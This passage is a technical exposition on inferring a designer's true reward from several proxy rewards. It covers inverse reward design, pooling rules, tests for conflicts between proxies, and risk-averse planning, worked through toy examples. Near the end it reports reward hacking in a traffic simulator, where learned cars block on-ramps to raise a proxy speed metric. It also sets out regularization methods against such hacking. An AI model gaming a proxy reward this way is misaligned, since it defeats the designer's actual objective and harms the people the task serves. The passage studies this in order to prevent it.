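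MIRD did slightly better here than MIRD-IF because, of the four recombinations, two reward toast more than cake, one rewards cake more, and one rewards them equally. The uniform-points rule and MIRD-IF are therefore not quite balanced in this case, which casts doubt on their entries in the table.

With both MIRD and MIRD-IF, the robot sometimes did nothing. If all the trajectories used to fit a sampled reward happen to end in toast, that reward may give cake and dough negative weights, although zero weights would explain the demonstrations just as well. The negative weight on dough then discourages the robot from making it.

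### Proxies from different environments

Both theorems are about an agent that simulates both inputs in a single environment $M$. A designer might write one proxy for a kitchen full of glasses and another for a room with a person in it, and check each proxy only in its own room. The agent could still simulate both in the kitchen, and the theorems would hold there. But if the second proxy doesn't penalize breaking glasses, the minimum return they guarantee is that of a robot that breaks glasses.

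Alternatively, the agent could simulate each proxy in the room it was written for and fit one reward to all the trajectories. Theorem 1 would then no longer hold, because the best fit only has to match the feature totals summed over both rooms. Too much of a feature in one room can offset too little in the other, so the behaviour in the kitchen might not be a mixture of behaviours the designer approved.

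New test environments cause a similar problem even if both proxies come from the same environment. Suppose half of the simulated bookings from the flight list are for the \$1 flight and half are for the \$9 flight. The fitted reward has to make these two equally attractive and more attractive than the flights in between. Price in dollars plus duration in hours is 10 for these two flights but only 7 or 8 for the others, so the fit gives price and duration positive weights, about +2.3 per dollar and +2.3 per hour with $k = 1$. This reward reproduces the bookings on the original list, but an assistant that follows it would book a new flight that costs \$9 and takes 9 hours if one were offered.

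Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that when the agent will act in a new environment, the distribution has to contain the true reward itself, not just a reward that causes the same behaviour in training. MIRD-IF only partly meets this requirement. It simulates the recombined rewards but then fits new weights to the trajectories, so it recovers the behaviour of a recombination but not necessarily its weights. For an unseen feature, the weight depends entirely on the prior in the fit. The uniform-points rule is cruder, but it keeps the recombined weights unchanged.

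A linear pool of separate IRD posteriors can combine proxies from different environments because each posterior describes the true reward rather than behaviour in one environment. But it has no guarantee like Theorem 2, and in the grass and mud example it lost much of the information that two compatible proxies could have provided together.

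## What each rule infers when proxies conflict

How well each rule does depends partly on which of three kinds of conflict occurs. Two proxies may produce behaviour in training that no single true reward would make optimal. They may assign different values to an unseen feature. Or each may work where the designer checked it, but lead to different behaviour in a new state that combines features she had only seen separately.

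### Incompatible behaviour in training

In a made-up example, a robot has to cross two yards. In each yard, it can take a 6-step shortcut over some grass or a 10-step route around it. The shortcut crosses 2 grass cells in yard A and 4 in yard B. The robot goes around under the designer's proxy for A and takes the shortcut under her proxy for B. So she accepted four extra steps to avoid two grass cells in A, but not to avoid four in B.

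Let a grass cell cost $c$ steps on top of the step itself, with $c$ = 0.5, 1.5 or 3 equally likely before the agent reads any proxy. Set $\beta = 1$ and let the designer choose between two proxies in each yard, one per route. Going around costs 10, and the shortcut costs $6+2c$ in A and $6+4c$ in B, so the IRD likelihoods are

$$P(\text{around} \mid c, A) = \frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-10}+e^{-(6+2c)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{4-2c}}, \qquad P(\text{through} \mid c, B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{4c-4}}.$$

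| | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1.5$ | $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of going around in A | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.881 |
| Likelihood of going through in B | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.0003 |
| Product of the two | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.0003 |

The product rule divides the last row by its sum, 0.074. The two pools turn each of the other rows into a posterior and then average the posteriors with equal weights, one pool arithmetically and the other geometrically.

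The local-reward model needs a version for three discrete costs. Suppose that in each yard there is a 20% chance that the designer's local cost is a fresh draw from the three values instead of the shared one. Each likelihood $L(c)$ then becomes $0.8\,L(c) + 0.2\,\bar L$, where $\bar L$ is its average over the three costs (0.399 for A and 0.333 for B). The agent multiplies these adjusted likelihoods. The posteriors for the shared cost are:

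| Rule | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1.5$ | $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard A alone | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Yard B alone | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.004 |
| Equal logarithmic pool | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Local-reward model | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Equal linear pool | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

All four rules rank 0.5 as the most probable cost, but they differ on the other two. If grass costs 3, the designer was right about A and made a mistake in B that wastes 8 steps' worth of reward. With $\beta = 1$ such a mistake is very unlikely, so the product rule gives this cost almost no probability. The linear pool gives it 37%, because half of the pool is the posterior from A alone.

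If grass costs 1.5, the middle value, the shortcut is better in A (9 against 10) and the detour is better in B (10 against 12), so the designer chose the wrong proxy in both yards. The product rule still gives this cost a probability of 43%, because the two mistakes waste only 1 and 2 steps. Together they are nearly as probable as the single 3-step mistake she must have made in A if grass costs 0.5.

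If the likelihoods are right, the product rule's probabilities of 0.56, 0.43 and 0.004 are correct, and the linear pool discards information about how bad a mistake would have to be. The reason to use the other rules, as with the toast and the cake, is that a likelihood may be wrong.

### Compromise or rejection

*Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of statistical work on this kind of problem, in which sources point to quite different values of the same quantity. Traditional models with normal distributions usually produce a compromise value, which every source may make improbable. Models with heavy-tailed distributions, which give large errors more probability, typically favour one source and partly or wholly reject the other as the conflict grows.

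The difference comes from how fast the probability of an error falls as the error grows. Suppose two sources differ by 6 units. Either one of them is right and the other is off by 6, or the truth lies halfway between and both are off by 3. The table gives the penalty for each explanation, meaning how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum, with a scale of 1 throughout:

| Error distribution | One error of 6 | Two errors of 3 |
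|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18 | 9 |
| Exponential in the size of the error | 6 | 6 |
| Cauchy (heavy-tailed) | 3.6 | 4.6 |

With normal errors, the point halfway between the two sources' values is about 8,000 times as probable as either value. With Cauchy errors, it is less than half as probable as either, so the posterior has a peak near each value.

The IRD likelihood resembles the middle row because it falls roughly exponentially with the reward wasted by mistakes. One large mistake therefore lowers it about as much as several small ones that waste the same total. That is why the results for 0.5 and 1.5 are so close in the yards, where both imply a total waste of 3 steps.

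The product posterior also depends on which costs are possible. If $c$ could take any value, the posterior would concentrate near $c = 1$ as $\beta$ grew. At that cost, the two routes in B are equally good and the detour in A wastes 2 steps, which is the smallest possible total waste across A and B.

A third yard makes the compromise clearer. Suppose yard C has the same layout as A, and the designer independently writes a proxy for it that also sends the robot around. Two proxies now suggest a high cost and one suggests a low cost. The product rule gives 79% probability to a cost of 1.5, which would make all three proxies mistakes. The local-reward model gives 62% to a cost of 3, which would make only B's proxy a mistake. An equally weighted linear pool of the three posteriors also gives 3 the highest probability, at 49%.

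The local-reward model behaves like a heavy-tailed one because its likelihoods have a lower bound. The 20% chance of a fresh draw keeps the adjusted likelihood at 0.067 or more, however badly a cost explains the shortcut in B, so other proxies can outweigh B's. For a cost of 3, the adjusted likelihood is about 200 times the original.

Gagnon (2021) similarly studies heavy-tailed priors for regression, where the conflict is between the prior and the data. O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the existing proofs cover fairly simple models and do not begin to address the ones statisticians routinely use. An IRD likelihood that contains a planning problem is even further from the proven cases, so the comparison explains the behaviour in the yards but doesn't guarantee it elsewhere.

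### One reward for both yards hides the conflict

The agent can see the conflict in the example only because the designer wrote two proxies. No single proxy that charges for steps causes both behaviours. To send the robot around in A, it has to charge more than 2 steps for each grass cell, and to send the robot through in B, it has to charge less than 1. (A proxy that *paid* the robot 1 for every step and 1.5 for every grass cell would do it, but a designer would be unlikely to accept a robot that likes long walks on the grass.)

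A designer who must write one reward for both yards therefore has three options. A grass cost above 2 sends the robot around the grass in both yards. A cost between 1 and 2 sends it through the grass in A and around it in B, and a cost below 1 sends it through the grass in both. With any of these, she gives up at least one of the behaviours she would have chosen for each yard separately.

The designer's real preferences about the two yards fit none of the three possible true costs, but the agent gets no sign of this. Scoring each option by its summed true return, as He and Dragan do, and averaging over the three costs gives the options probabilities of 38%, 30% and 32%, so none of them would be surprising. Depending on her choice, the agent's posterior would then put 78% on a true cost of 3, 74% on 1.5 or 91% on 0.5, so it would be fairly confident in all three cases.

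The history of revisions may still show the conflict. If the designer first tunes the reward for environment A alone and later changes it because of environment B, the old version still shows that she wanted the detour in A. An agent that sees only the last version doesn't have that information.

He and Dragan assume that one true reward produces the desired behaviour in every environment, during development and after deployment. If so, the two choices in the yards must include a mistake. Separate proxies at least let the agent test this assumption.

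### Detecting a conflict from the marginal likelihood

When the product rule rescales its numbers, it discards their sum, 0.074, which is small enough to signal that the proxies conflict. Averaged over the prior, the probability of the designer's two proxies is $0.074/3 \approx 2.5\%$. This is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigned to the evidence in advance. The other three pairs of behaviours had probabilities of 37%, 31% and 29%.

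A low marginal likelihood is not enough by itself to show a conflict, because with a hundred routes in each yard every pair of proxies would be improbable. Cosmologists, who have to decide whether measurements from different telescopes are compatible, use a ratio instead:

$$R = \frac{P(\tilde\theta_A, \tilde\theta_B)}{P(\tilde\theta_A)\,P(\tilde\theta_B)} = \frac{P(\tilde\theta_B \mid \tilde\theta_A)}{P(\tilde\theta_B)}.$$

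Handley and Lemos (2019), in *Quantifying tensions in cosmological parameters*, interpret $R$ as the factor by which one dataset raises or lowers confidence in the other. If $R$ is far below 1, they recommend not combining the two, because the model or at least one of the datasets probably has a problem. In the yards, $R$ is 0.19. Reading the proxy for A lowers the probability the agent gives the shortcut in B from a prior of 33% to 6%.

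*Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification* (2026) instead interprets $R$ as comparing the hypothesis that one set of parameters describes both datasets with the extreme alternative that each dataset needs its own. For proxies, the alternative is the local-reward model with unlimited variation, in which the designer's objective in A gives no information about her objective in B. An $R$ of 0.19 favours this alternative by about 5 to 1.

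The ratio $R$ depends on the prior. Suppose $\beta$ is very large, one proxy implies a grass cost between 1 and 2, and another implies a cost between 1.9 and 2.9, so the two ranges barely overlap. With a flat prior from 0 to 5, $R$ is 0.5, which indicates a mild conflict. With a flat prior from 0 to 20, $R$ is 2, because the ranges would be less likely to overlap by chance. Handley and Lemos conclude that a wide prior can hide a conflict but not create one. They argue that a wide prior hid a conflict in data from the Dark Energy Survey, a survey of galaxies. The published ratio indicated agreement with data from the Planck satellite, but narrower, still reasonable priors brought it below 1.

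This one-sided guarantee does not hold for all proxies. It applies when the data confine the answer to a region well inside the prior, but many proxies only limit the answer on one side. For example, the detour in A is right for every grass cost above 2. Adding a fourth candidate cost of 10 widens the prior but lowers $R$ from 0.19 to 0.13, because the new candidate fits A perfectly and does not fit B at all. An agent that uses $R$ on proxies should therefore try several priors before trusting either a warning or an all-clear.

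### Which proxy is the odd one out?

With two proxies, $R$ is symmetric, so it cannot show which one is wrong. With more, the agent can leave out each proxy in turn and predict it from the others. In the three-yard example, the proxies for A and C lower the probability of B's shortcut from 33% to 1.3%, while the proxies for B and C lower that of A's detour from 40% to 15%. The drop is much larger for B, which suggests that its proxy is the wrong one.

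*Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) describes a related method called node-splitting. The analyst infers the same quantity twice, once from one source and once from the rest, and checks how often a draw from one posterior exceeds a draw from the other. With the original two yards, a cost drawn from A's posterior is higher than one drawn from B's 93% of the time and lower 0.5% of the time.

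The agent should leave out the proxy it is checking. Yang and colleagues explain that the most widely used checks are too lenient because they compare the data with predictions from a posterior that has already used the same data. For example, the product posterior from A and B gives the detour in A a probability of 15% and the shortcut in B 55%, and neither looks alarming.

Their own proposal is to add a parameter for a suspected fault and measure how quickly the log marginal likelihood rises as that parameter moves away from its default. This fits the local-reward model well. Let the parameter be the chance of a fresh draw in each yard, with a default of zero. For two proxies, the rate of increase works out at

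$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log P(\tilde\theta_A, \tilde\theta_B \mid \varepsilon)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = 2\left(\frac{1}{R} - 1\right).$$

It is positive exactly when $R$ is below 1, so the two tests agree on when a little local variation would make the proxies more probable. It is about 8.8 in the yards.

According to *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013), checking every source requires a new run of the model for each split, and many checks will produce some false alarms. The reruns are a less serious problem for the product rule, since an agent that has stored the likelihoods can leave out an environment by dropping one factor. False alarms remain a problem, because twenty independent checks at the 5% level produce one on average even if nothing is wrong.

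These tests detect only disagreement between proxies. If a designer forgets about flower beds in every yard, the proxies will agree perfectly, and $R$ may even be large.

### Raising the designer rationality

Since $\beta$ represents trust in the designer, a higher value might seem to help the agent work out what she meant. In a conflict, it makes the rules more confident in different answers. With $\beta = 5$, the posteriors from the two original yards are:

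| Rule | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1.5$ | $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Equal logarithmic pool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Local-reward model | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Equal linear pool | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.50 |

The product rule and the logarithmic pool exclude the highest cost because they favor the smallest total error. The local-reward model and the linear pool nearly exclude the middle cost, under which the designer was wrong twice, and keep both costs under which she was right once. A planner would therefore prepare for different possibilities depending on which posterior it used.

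As $\beta$ rises from 1 to 5, the marginal likelihood falls from 2.5% to about one in five million under the product rule, but only from 6.4% to 4.0% under the local-reward model. The likelihood ratio in favour of the local-reward model is therefore less than 3 to 1 when $\beta$ is 1, but about 200,000 to 1 when it is 5. Conflict between proxies is much stronger evidence against the single-objective model when the designer is careful.

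If the agent is unsure about $\beta$, it can attribute the conflict to the designer's carelessness instead. The marginal likelihood under the product rule rises to 8.3% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 25% at $\beta = 0$, where the designer picks at random. An agent that infers $\beta$ together with the cost will shift towards these low values and become less certain about the cost, which partly corrects the product rule's overconfidence. However, a low $\beta$ shared by all environments also weakens the evidence from proxies that were not involved in the conflict.

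### Different numbers for an unseen feature

Now suppose neither yard contains lava, and the designer gives lava a weight of +1 in her proxy for A and −5 in her proxy for B. These weights affect nothing she could have observed, even though they look contradictory.

Every rule that starts from IRD likelihoods ignores them. With independent weights, the product rule and the local-reward model leave the prior for an unseen feature unchanged, and the pools return it because an average of identical distributions is the same distribution. (If the prior links lava to grass, perhaps because people who dislike one rough surface tend to dislike others, evidence about grass will shift the belief about lava, and the rules can differ again. The typed numbers for lava still play no part.)

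$R$ also ignores them. Handley and Lemos stress that parameters the data do not constrain should not affect the comparison. In their example, adding the age of the cosmologist doing the calculation to a model of the universe would not change the model's marginal likelihood.

The simpler rules that Krasheninnikov and colleagues use as comparisons work on the typed numbers directly, so for them the conflict is real. If the proxies differ only on lava, the beliefs about its weight are:

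| Rule | Belief about the lava weight |
|---|---|
| Product, either pool or local-reward model, with IRD likelihoods | the prior |
| Gaussian | mean −2, standard deviation 0.71 |
| Additive, with equal weights | exactly −4 |
| Convex | spread from −5 to +1, with a 27% chance of being positive |
| Uniform points | −5 or +1, each with probability one half |
| MIRD and MIRD-IF | exactly 0, if the fit uses a prior centred on zero |

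The Gaussian rule represents the disagreement worst. It would have given the same posterior if the designer had typed −2 both times. Both numbers she typed are more than four standard deviations from its mean, so the agent is nearly certain that neither is right.

A test could reveal the problem, but $R$ can't be used here because the rule's flat prior is infinitely wide. Handley and Lemos remove the part of $R$ that comes from the width of the prior and call the result suspiciousness. For one normally distributed weight, it depends on the squared difference between the two estimates divided by the sum of their variances. Here that ratio is $36/2 = 18$, and a value this large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. Under the Gaussian rule's assumptions, the two typed numbers are very unlikely to occur together, yet its posterior is as narrow as it would be if they agreed.

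Heavy-tailed errors would replace the peak at −2 with peaks near −5 and +1. That represents the disagreement better, but it still treats the numbers as measurements of the true weight. Whether they are depends on how the designer chose them. A slider value is no evidence if she never touched the slider, but a designer who deliberately types −5 for lava in a yard without any has probably thought about lava, and the IRD likelihood discards that information.

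### Why MIRD shows no spread for lava

The last row of the table is an inference from how MIRD works, not a published result. When MIRD fits a reward to its simulated trajectories, it adjusts each weight until the agent would collect as much of that feature as they contain. For $n$ trajectories $D$, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the lava weight is

$$\frac{\partial \log P(D \mid \theta)}{\partial \theta_{\text{lava}}} = n k\big(\bar\phi_{\text{lava}}(D) - F_{\text{lava}}(\theta, M)\big) = n k\,(0 - 0) = 0,$$

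where $\bar\phi_{\text{lava}}(D)$ is the average amount of lava in the simulated trajectories and $k$ is the rationality parameter. No trajectory in a lava-free yard can contain any, so the data never push the weight in either direction. With a normal prior centred on zero, the only remaining force pulls the weight to zero. Without a prior, it stays wherever the optimiser started.

The mixing weight and the simulated trajectories change from sample to sample, but the slope for lava is always zero, so every sampled reward has the same lava weight. MIRD-IF has the same problem, since it only changes which rewards the agent simulates.

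The result resembles the IRD answer because a prior centred on zero also has a mean of zero, but the spread is different. An IRD posterior with a wide prior includes reward functions in which lava is terrible, while lava is harmless under every MIRD sample. An agent that checks for disagreement among its MIRD samples will therefore find none about lava, the feature it knows least about.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues could avoid this by changing one step. Their general formula allows any distribution over rewards given the simulated trajectories, and they put all the probability on the single best fit. Drawing a reward from the full posterior instead would restore the prior's spread over lava's reward. But the proof that MIRD only mixes the behaviours of its inputs depends on using the best fit, so that guarantee would no longer hold exactly.

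### Features that first meet in a new state

Sometimes the evidence from training is compatible, and the proxies disagree only in a new state that combines their features. In another made-up example, a designer tunes a robot arm in a kitchen with glasses and in a living room with a person. In both rooms, the direct route passes close to the glasses or the person, and a detour takes 2 seconds longer. Her kitchen proxy gives a penalty of 1 for passing a glass and 0 for passing a person, so the arm takes the direct route. Her living-room proxy gives a penalty of 4 for passing a person and 0 for passing a glass, so the arm takes the detour.

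In a third room, the arm has to pass either a glass or a person, and both routes take equally long. The kitchen proxy sends it past the person, because it assigns zero to passing a person, and the living-room proxy sends it past the glass, because it assigns zero to passing a glass. The proxies conflict if these zeros are taken literally, but neither zero had any effect in training, so they are no more informative than the numbers for lava.

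Suppose the true cost of passing each object is either 1 or 4 seconds, with all four combinations equally likely at first, and $\beta = 1$. The kitchen proxy then makes a low cost for glasses 86% likely, and the living-room proxy makes a high cost for people 77% likely. Since each proxy is evidence about a different cost, $R$ is exactly 1 and gives no warning. The rules reach these conclusions about the third room (for the local-reward model, each cost has its own 20% chance of a fresh draw in every room, including the third):

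| Rule | Glass costs less to pass | Equal | Person costs less to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Local-reward model | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Equal logarithmic pool | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Equal linear pool | 41% | 50% | 9% |

All four rules favour passing the glass, the product rule by 20 to 1 and the others by between 4 and 6 to 1. As with grass and mud, the broader distributions are a pure loss here if the designer has one objective. Only the local-reward model includes a specific reason for caution, which is that the third room may have its own local costs.

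The rules that use typed numbers depend on what the designer happened to enter for the object missing from each environment. The additive rule gives sensible penalties of 1 and 4, but only because she typed zeros. The Gaussian rule averages each zero with the informative number, which halves both penalties. The uniform-points rule gives each of the four recombinations a probability of one quarter, including one in which the arm protects the glass rather than the person. If the agent runs MIRD in the kitchen, people are an unseen feature, so every fitted reward gives them the default weight. The same happens to glasses if it runs MIRD in the living room.

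Even the product rule can make this comparison only because the designer traded both objects against time. If the designer had traded glasses against seconds in the kitchen and people against battery use in the living room, the agent would know two exchange rates but have no way to connect them. It would need a prior, or a third environment in which the designer traded seconds against battery use.

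The features may also interact. Carrying a full glass over someone's head probably deserves a larger penalty than the sum of the penalties for passing a glass and passing a person. A linear reward can only add the two, and neither proxy could have revealed the difference because neither training room contained both a glass and a person.

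## How the planner's attitude to risk changes the outcome

With linear rewards, an agent that maximises expected reward needs only the mean of its posterior. Two posteriors with the same mean therefore lead to the same plan, even if one has one narrow peak and the other has two peaks far apart. A conservative rule that widens the posterior can change the plan only by moving the mean, as the mixture did for grass and mud.

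Conservative rules are meant to preserve spread in the distribution over rewards, but spread by itself doesn't change the plan of an agent that maximises expected reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also assume such an agent, though they make spread matter in two other ways. Their impact penalty doesn't let a gain under one reward cancel a loss under another. The agent can also ask Alice questions, and a question is worth more when the possible answers would lead to different plans.

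For an unseen feature such as lava, the planner matters more than the combination rule, because every rule based on IRD likelihoods returns the prior for that feature. If that prior has a mean of zero, an agent that plans with the mean will cross lava to save a step, while a risk-averse agent will go around it.

### A decision in a new yard

The conflicting proxies for yards A and B show how the rule and the planner interact. Suppose the robot enters a new yard, D, where it can cross the grass in 4 steps, passing over 3 grass cells, or go around it in 9 steps. If each grass cell adds a cost of $c$, crossing costs $4+3c$, which is 5.5, 8.5 or 13 when $c$ is 0.5, 1.5 or 3. Going around costs 9, so it is better only for the highest of these three values.

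The table shows what each posterior implies, with $\beta = 1$ as before. (For the local-reward model, the figures refer to the cost in yard D itself, which has its own 20% chance of being a fresh draw.)

| Rule | Mean grass cost | Expected cost of going through | Probability that grass costs 3 | Plan for the mean | Plan for the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.94 | 6.8 | 0.4% | through | through |
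| Equal logarithmic pool | 1.05 | 7.2 | 4.3% | through | through |
| Local-reward model | 1.48 | 8.4 | 29% | through | around |
| Equal linear pool | 1.59 | 8.8 | 37% | through | around |

Going around the grass always costs 9, and an agent that plans with the mean goes through the grass under every rule. The last column is for an agent that plans for the highest grass cost it considers at least 5% likely. With the linear pool or the local-reward model, that grass cost is 3, which makes the total cost of going through 13, so the agent goes around. With the product or the logarithmic pool, the grass cost is 1.5 and the total is 8.5, so the agent goes through.

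For an agent that believes the linear pool, going around, the cautious choice, is only 0.2 steps worse on average than going through, and it lowers the worst outcome from 13 to 9. For an agent that believes the product, going around is 2.2 steps worse on average and guards against an outcome with a probability of only 0.4%, so the agent is correct to go through if the likelihoods are right.

The 5% cutoff is arbitrary, and the logarithmic pool falls just below it. With a cutoff of 4%, that agent would go around too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to other risk-averse methods, including conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst few per cent of outcomes instead of taking a single worst case. Averaged over the worst 5%, the penalty for going through is 12.4 under the logarithmic pool and 8.9 under the product. The agent using the logarithmic pool then goes around, while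 the one using the product still chooses to go through by a small margin.

### The worst case among samples

The planner in the Lavaland experiments used a sample of rewards from the posterior, with no probability cutoff. A low-probability reward matters to such a planner only if it happens to be in the sample.

Suppose the agent draws 100 independent samples from the product posterior. The exact probability of a grass cost of 3 is 0.00398, so the probability that the sample misses it is

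$$(1-0.00398)^{100} \approx 0.67.$$

About two times in three, the agent never considers the highest cost and goes through; otherwise, it goes around. With 1,000 samples, it would find the highest cost 98% of the time, so a faster computer that allowed more samples would make the same agent go around more often. Samples from the Metropolis algorithm resemble their neighbours, so in practice the agent would need more of them. With 100 samples from the logarithmic pool, it would almost always go around, since the chance of missing the highest cost is about 1%.

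More samples can't make up for a posterior that has practically excluded the true reward. At $\beta = 5$, the product rule gives the highest grass penalty a probability of less than one in 100 billion, so no sample of realistic size would contain it. Risk-averse planning protects only against rewards that remain plausible after inference. This also limits its use with MIRD, because all MIRD samples give lava the same weight and none is worse than the others.

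### One worst case per route or per step

The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* compares two ways to take the minimum over sampled rewards $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$. The agent can look for the trajectory with the best worst-case total, or take the minimum separately at every time step and add up the results:

$$\arg\max_\xi\, \min_i\, \theta_i\cdot\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \arg\max_\xi \sum_{t} \min_i\, \theta_i\cdot\phi(s_t).$$

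In yard D, both versions give the same answer because only one cost is uncertain. They can differ when two costs are uncertain. Suppose the agent has two samples. In one, a grass cell costs 3 and a mud cell costs 1, and in the other the costs are reversed. The direct route crosses one cell of each, and a detour takes 5 extra steps. The direct route costs 4 extra under both samples, so an agent that takes the minimum over the whole route goes direct. An agent that takes the minimum at each step counts 3 for the grass and 3 for the mud, so it chooses the detour, even though the detour is worse under both samples.

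Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the second version, which takes the minimum at each step, substantially more robust, even though it looks too pessimistic. This choice made the largest difference of any in their comparison. They suggest that approximate inference is the reason. An agent that takes the minimum at each step needs one sample in which lava is bad and another in which some other terrain is bad, whereas an agent that takes the minimum over the whole route needs a single sample that has the worst case for every terrain at once.

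Such a sample can be rare. Suppose three unfamiliar terrains each have an independent 10% chance of being terrible. Among 100 samples, the agent will almost certainly find at least one in which any given terrain is terrible, but the chance of finding one in which all three are terrible is under 10%. The second version's pessimism partly makes up for having too few samples.

The minimum at each state is also easier to compute, and it is an ordinary reward function, so a standard planner can use it. The minimum over a whole trajectory may not break down into rewards for single states, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues refer to a linear programming method for that case.

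### Worse than what?

The choice of zero for each feature doesn't affect an agent that maximises expected reward. Subtracting the same feature totals from every trajectory shifts all the returns under a given reward by the same amount, so the ranking of trajectories stays the same. With a worst-case planner the ranking can change, because the shift differs between sampled rewards and can change which of them gives the lowest return.

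Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a choice between two actions. If we shift the features so that the second action has a value of zero under every reward in the sample, its worst case is also zero, and the agent will choose it unless the first action is better under every one of those rewards. Shifting the features so that the first action has a value of zero favors the first action instead. A feature's zero point is usually arbitrary, so the agent needs a deliberately chosen reference point to compare each trajectory with before taking the minimum over the sampled rewards.

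They tried three:

- The initial state. The agent sets the features of its starting state to zero, so staying put has the same value under every reward. If it is very uncertain about everything else, it tries not to move.
- The training feature counts. The agent compares each trajectory with the feature expectations of the proxy in its training environment, $F(\tilde\theta, M)$. If in doubt, it tries to reproduce what it would have collected there.
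- The other available trajectories. The agent subtracts the logarithm of the maximum-entropy normaliser, $\log\int\exp(\theta_i\cdot\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$. The result is the log probability that a noisy agent with reward $\theta_i$ would take this trajectory, so a good score means that the trajectory compares well with the alternatives under every sampled reward.

The training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues believe this is because the training and test maps were similar, so the agent could usually find a route like the ones from training despite the lava. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They made this comparison before the main experiment, using two of its four conditions, so the Lavaland results for those conditions may slightly overstate performance.

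With several training environments, there is no longer a single set of training feature counts. In the example, the robot took 10 steps and crossed no grass in yard A, but took 6 steps and crossed 4 grass cells in yard B. The next table shows what happens in yard D if the agent considers all three grass costs, as it does with the linear pool or the local-reward model:

| Reference point | Worst case for going through | Worst case for going around | Choice |
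|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at the start | −13 | −9 | around |
| Behaviour in yard A | −3 | +1 | around |
| Behaviour in yard B | +2.5 | −1 | through |
| Other trajectories in yard D | −4.0 | −3.5 | around |

Using the behaviour in B as the reference point reverses the decision because that behaviour includes so much grass. If the penalty for grass is large, the behaviour in B is heavily penalised too, and both routes in D compare well with it. The worst case is then a small penalty, under which the detour wastes 3.5 steps. Averaging the counts from A and B also sends the robot through the grass, with a worst case of +1 against 0 for the detour. So the conflict between the proxies, which the conservative rules preserved in the posterior, reappears in the choice of reference point.

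The reference point matters only if the better route differs between the rewards under consideration. With the product rule and the 5% cutoff, going through the grass is better for both remaining grass costs, so the choice of reference point makes no difference.

### Good surprises and the option to ask

Worst-case planning also keeps the agent away from good surprises, like an unfamiliar pot of gold. Suppose an unfamiliar object has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. Its expected value is +8, but a worst-case planner treats it like an object known to be worth −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this problem, because the agent can use the uncertainty in its posterior to choose what to ask. They did not test this.

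How much the robot expects to gain from asking about the true grass cost depends heavily on the combination rule. Learning the cost before choosing in yard D would change its plan only if the cost was 3, and would then save 4 steps. On average, the robot expects the answer to save 1.5 steps under the linear pool, 1.1 under the local-reward model, 0.17 under the logarithmic pool and 0.016 under the product. If asking takes as long as one step, the robot will ask only under the linear pool or the local-reward model.

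All four figures are for an agent that plans with the mean, so if the agent can ask, the spread matters even without risk aversion. An agent that asks about the gold doesn't have to give it up. But the designer may not be available when the robot reaches the yard, and then the agent still needs some attitude to risk.

### Rewards correlated with one proxy

Comparing with the training feature counts pulls the agent towards familiar behaviour. A separate line of work starts from the same idea without using a posterior. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers usually imagine some distribution of behaviour and write a reward that captures their objective under that distribution. For example, a designer who watches ordinary traffic might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes.

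They represent the familiar behaviour by a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which they call the base policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over states and actions drawn from the reference policy's occupancy measure, is $r > 0$. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

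In the traffic simulator, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Average speed on the motorway went up, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so the correlation between speed and commute time in ordinary traffic did not apply when the self-driving cars did.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for leaving familiar territory. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises

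$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

Here $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the average proxy reward of policy $\pi$, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the policy differs from the reference policy. A policy that spends all its time on something the reference policy does 1% of the time has a divergence of 99. In the theory, $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

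In the traffic simulator, optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward from −2,280 to −57,380. With the penalty, the true reward rose to −1,150. However, that result is for the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to identify.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, turns this into a worst-case problem. The agent considers every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and trains for the worst of them. If we scale all rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the set is

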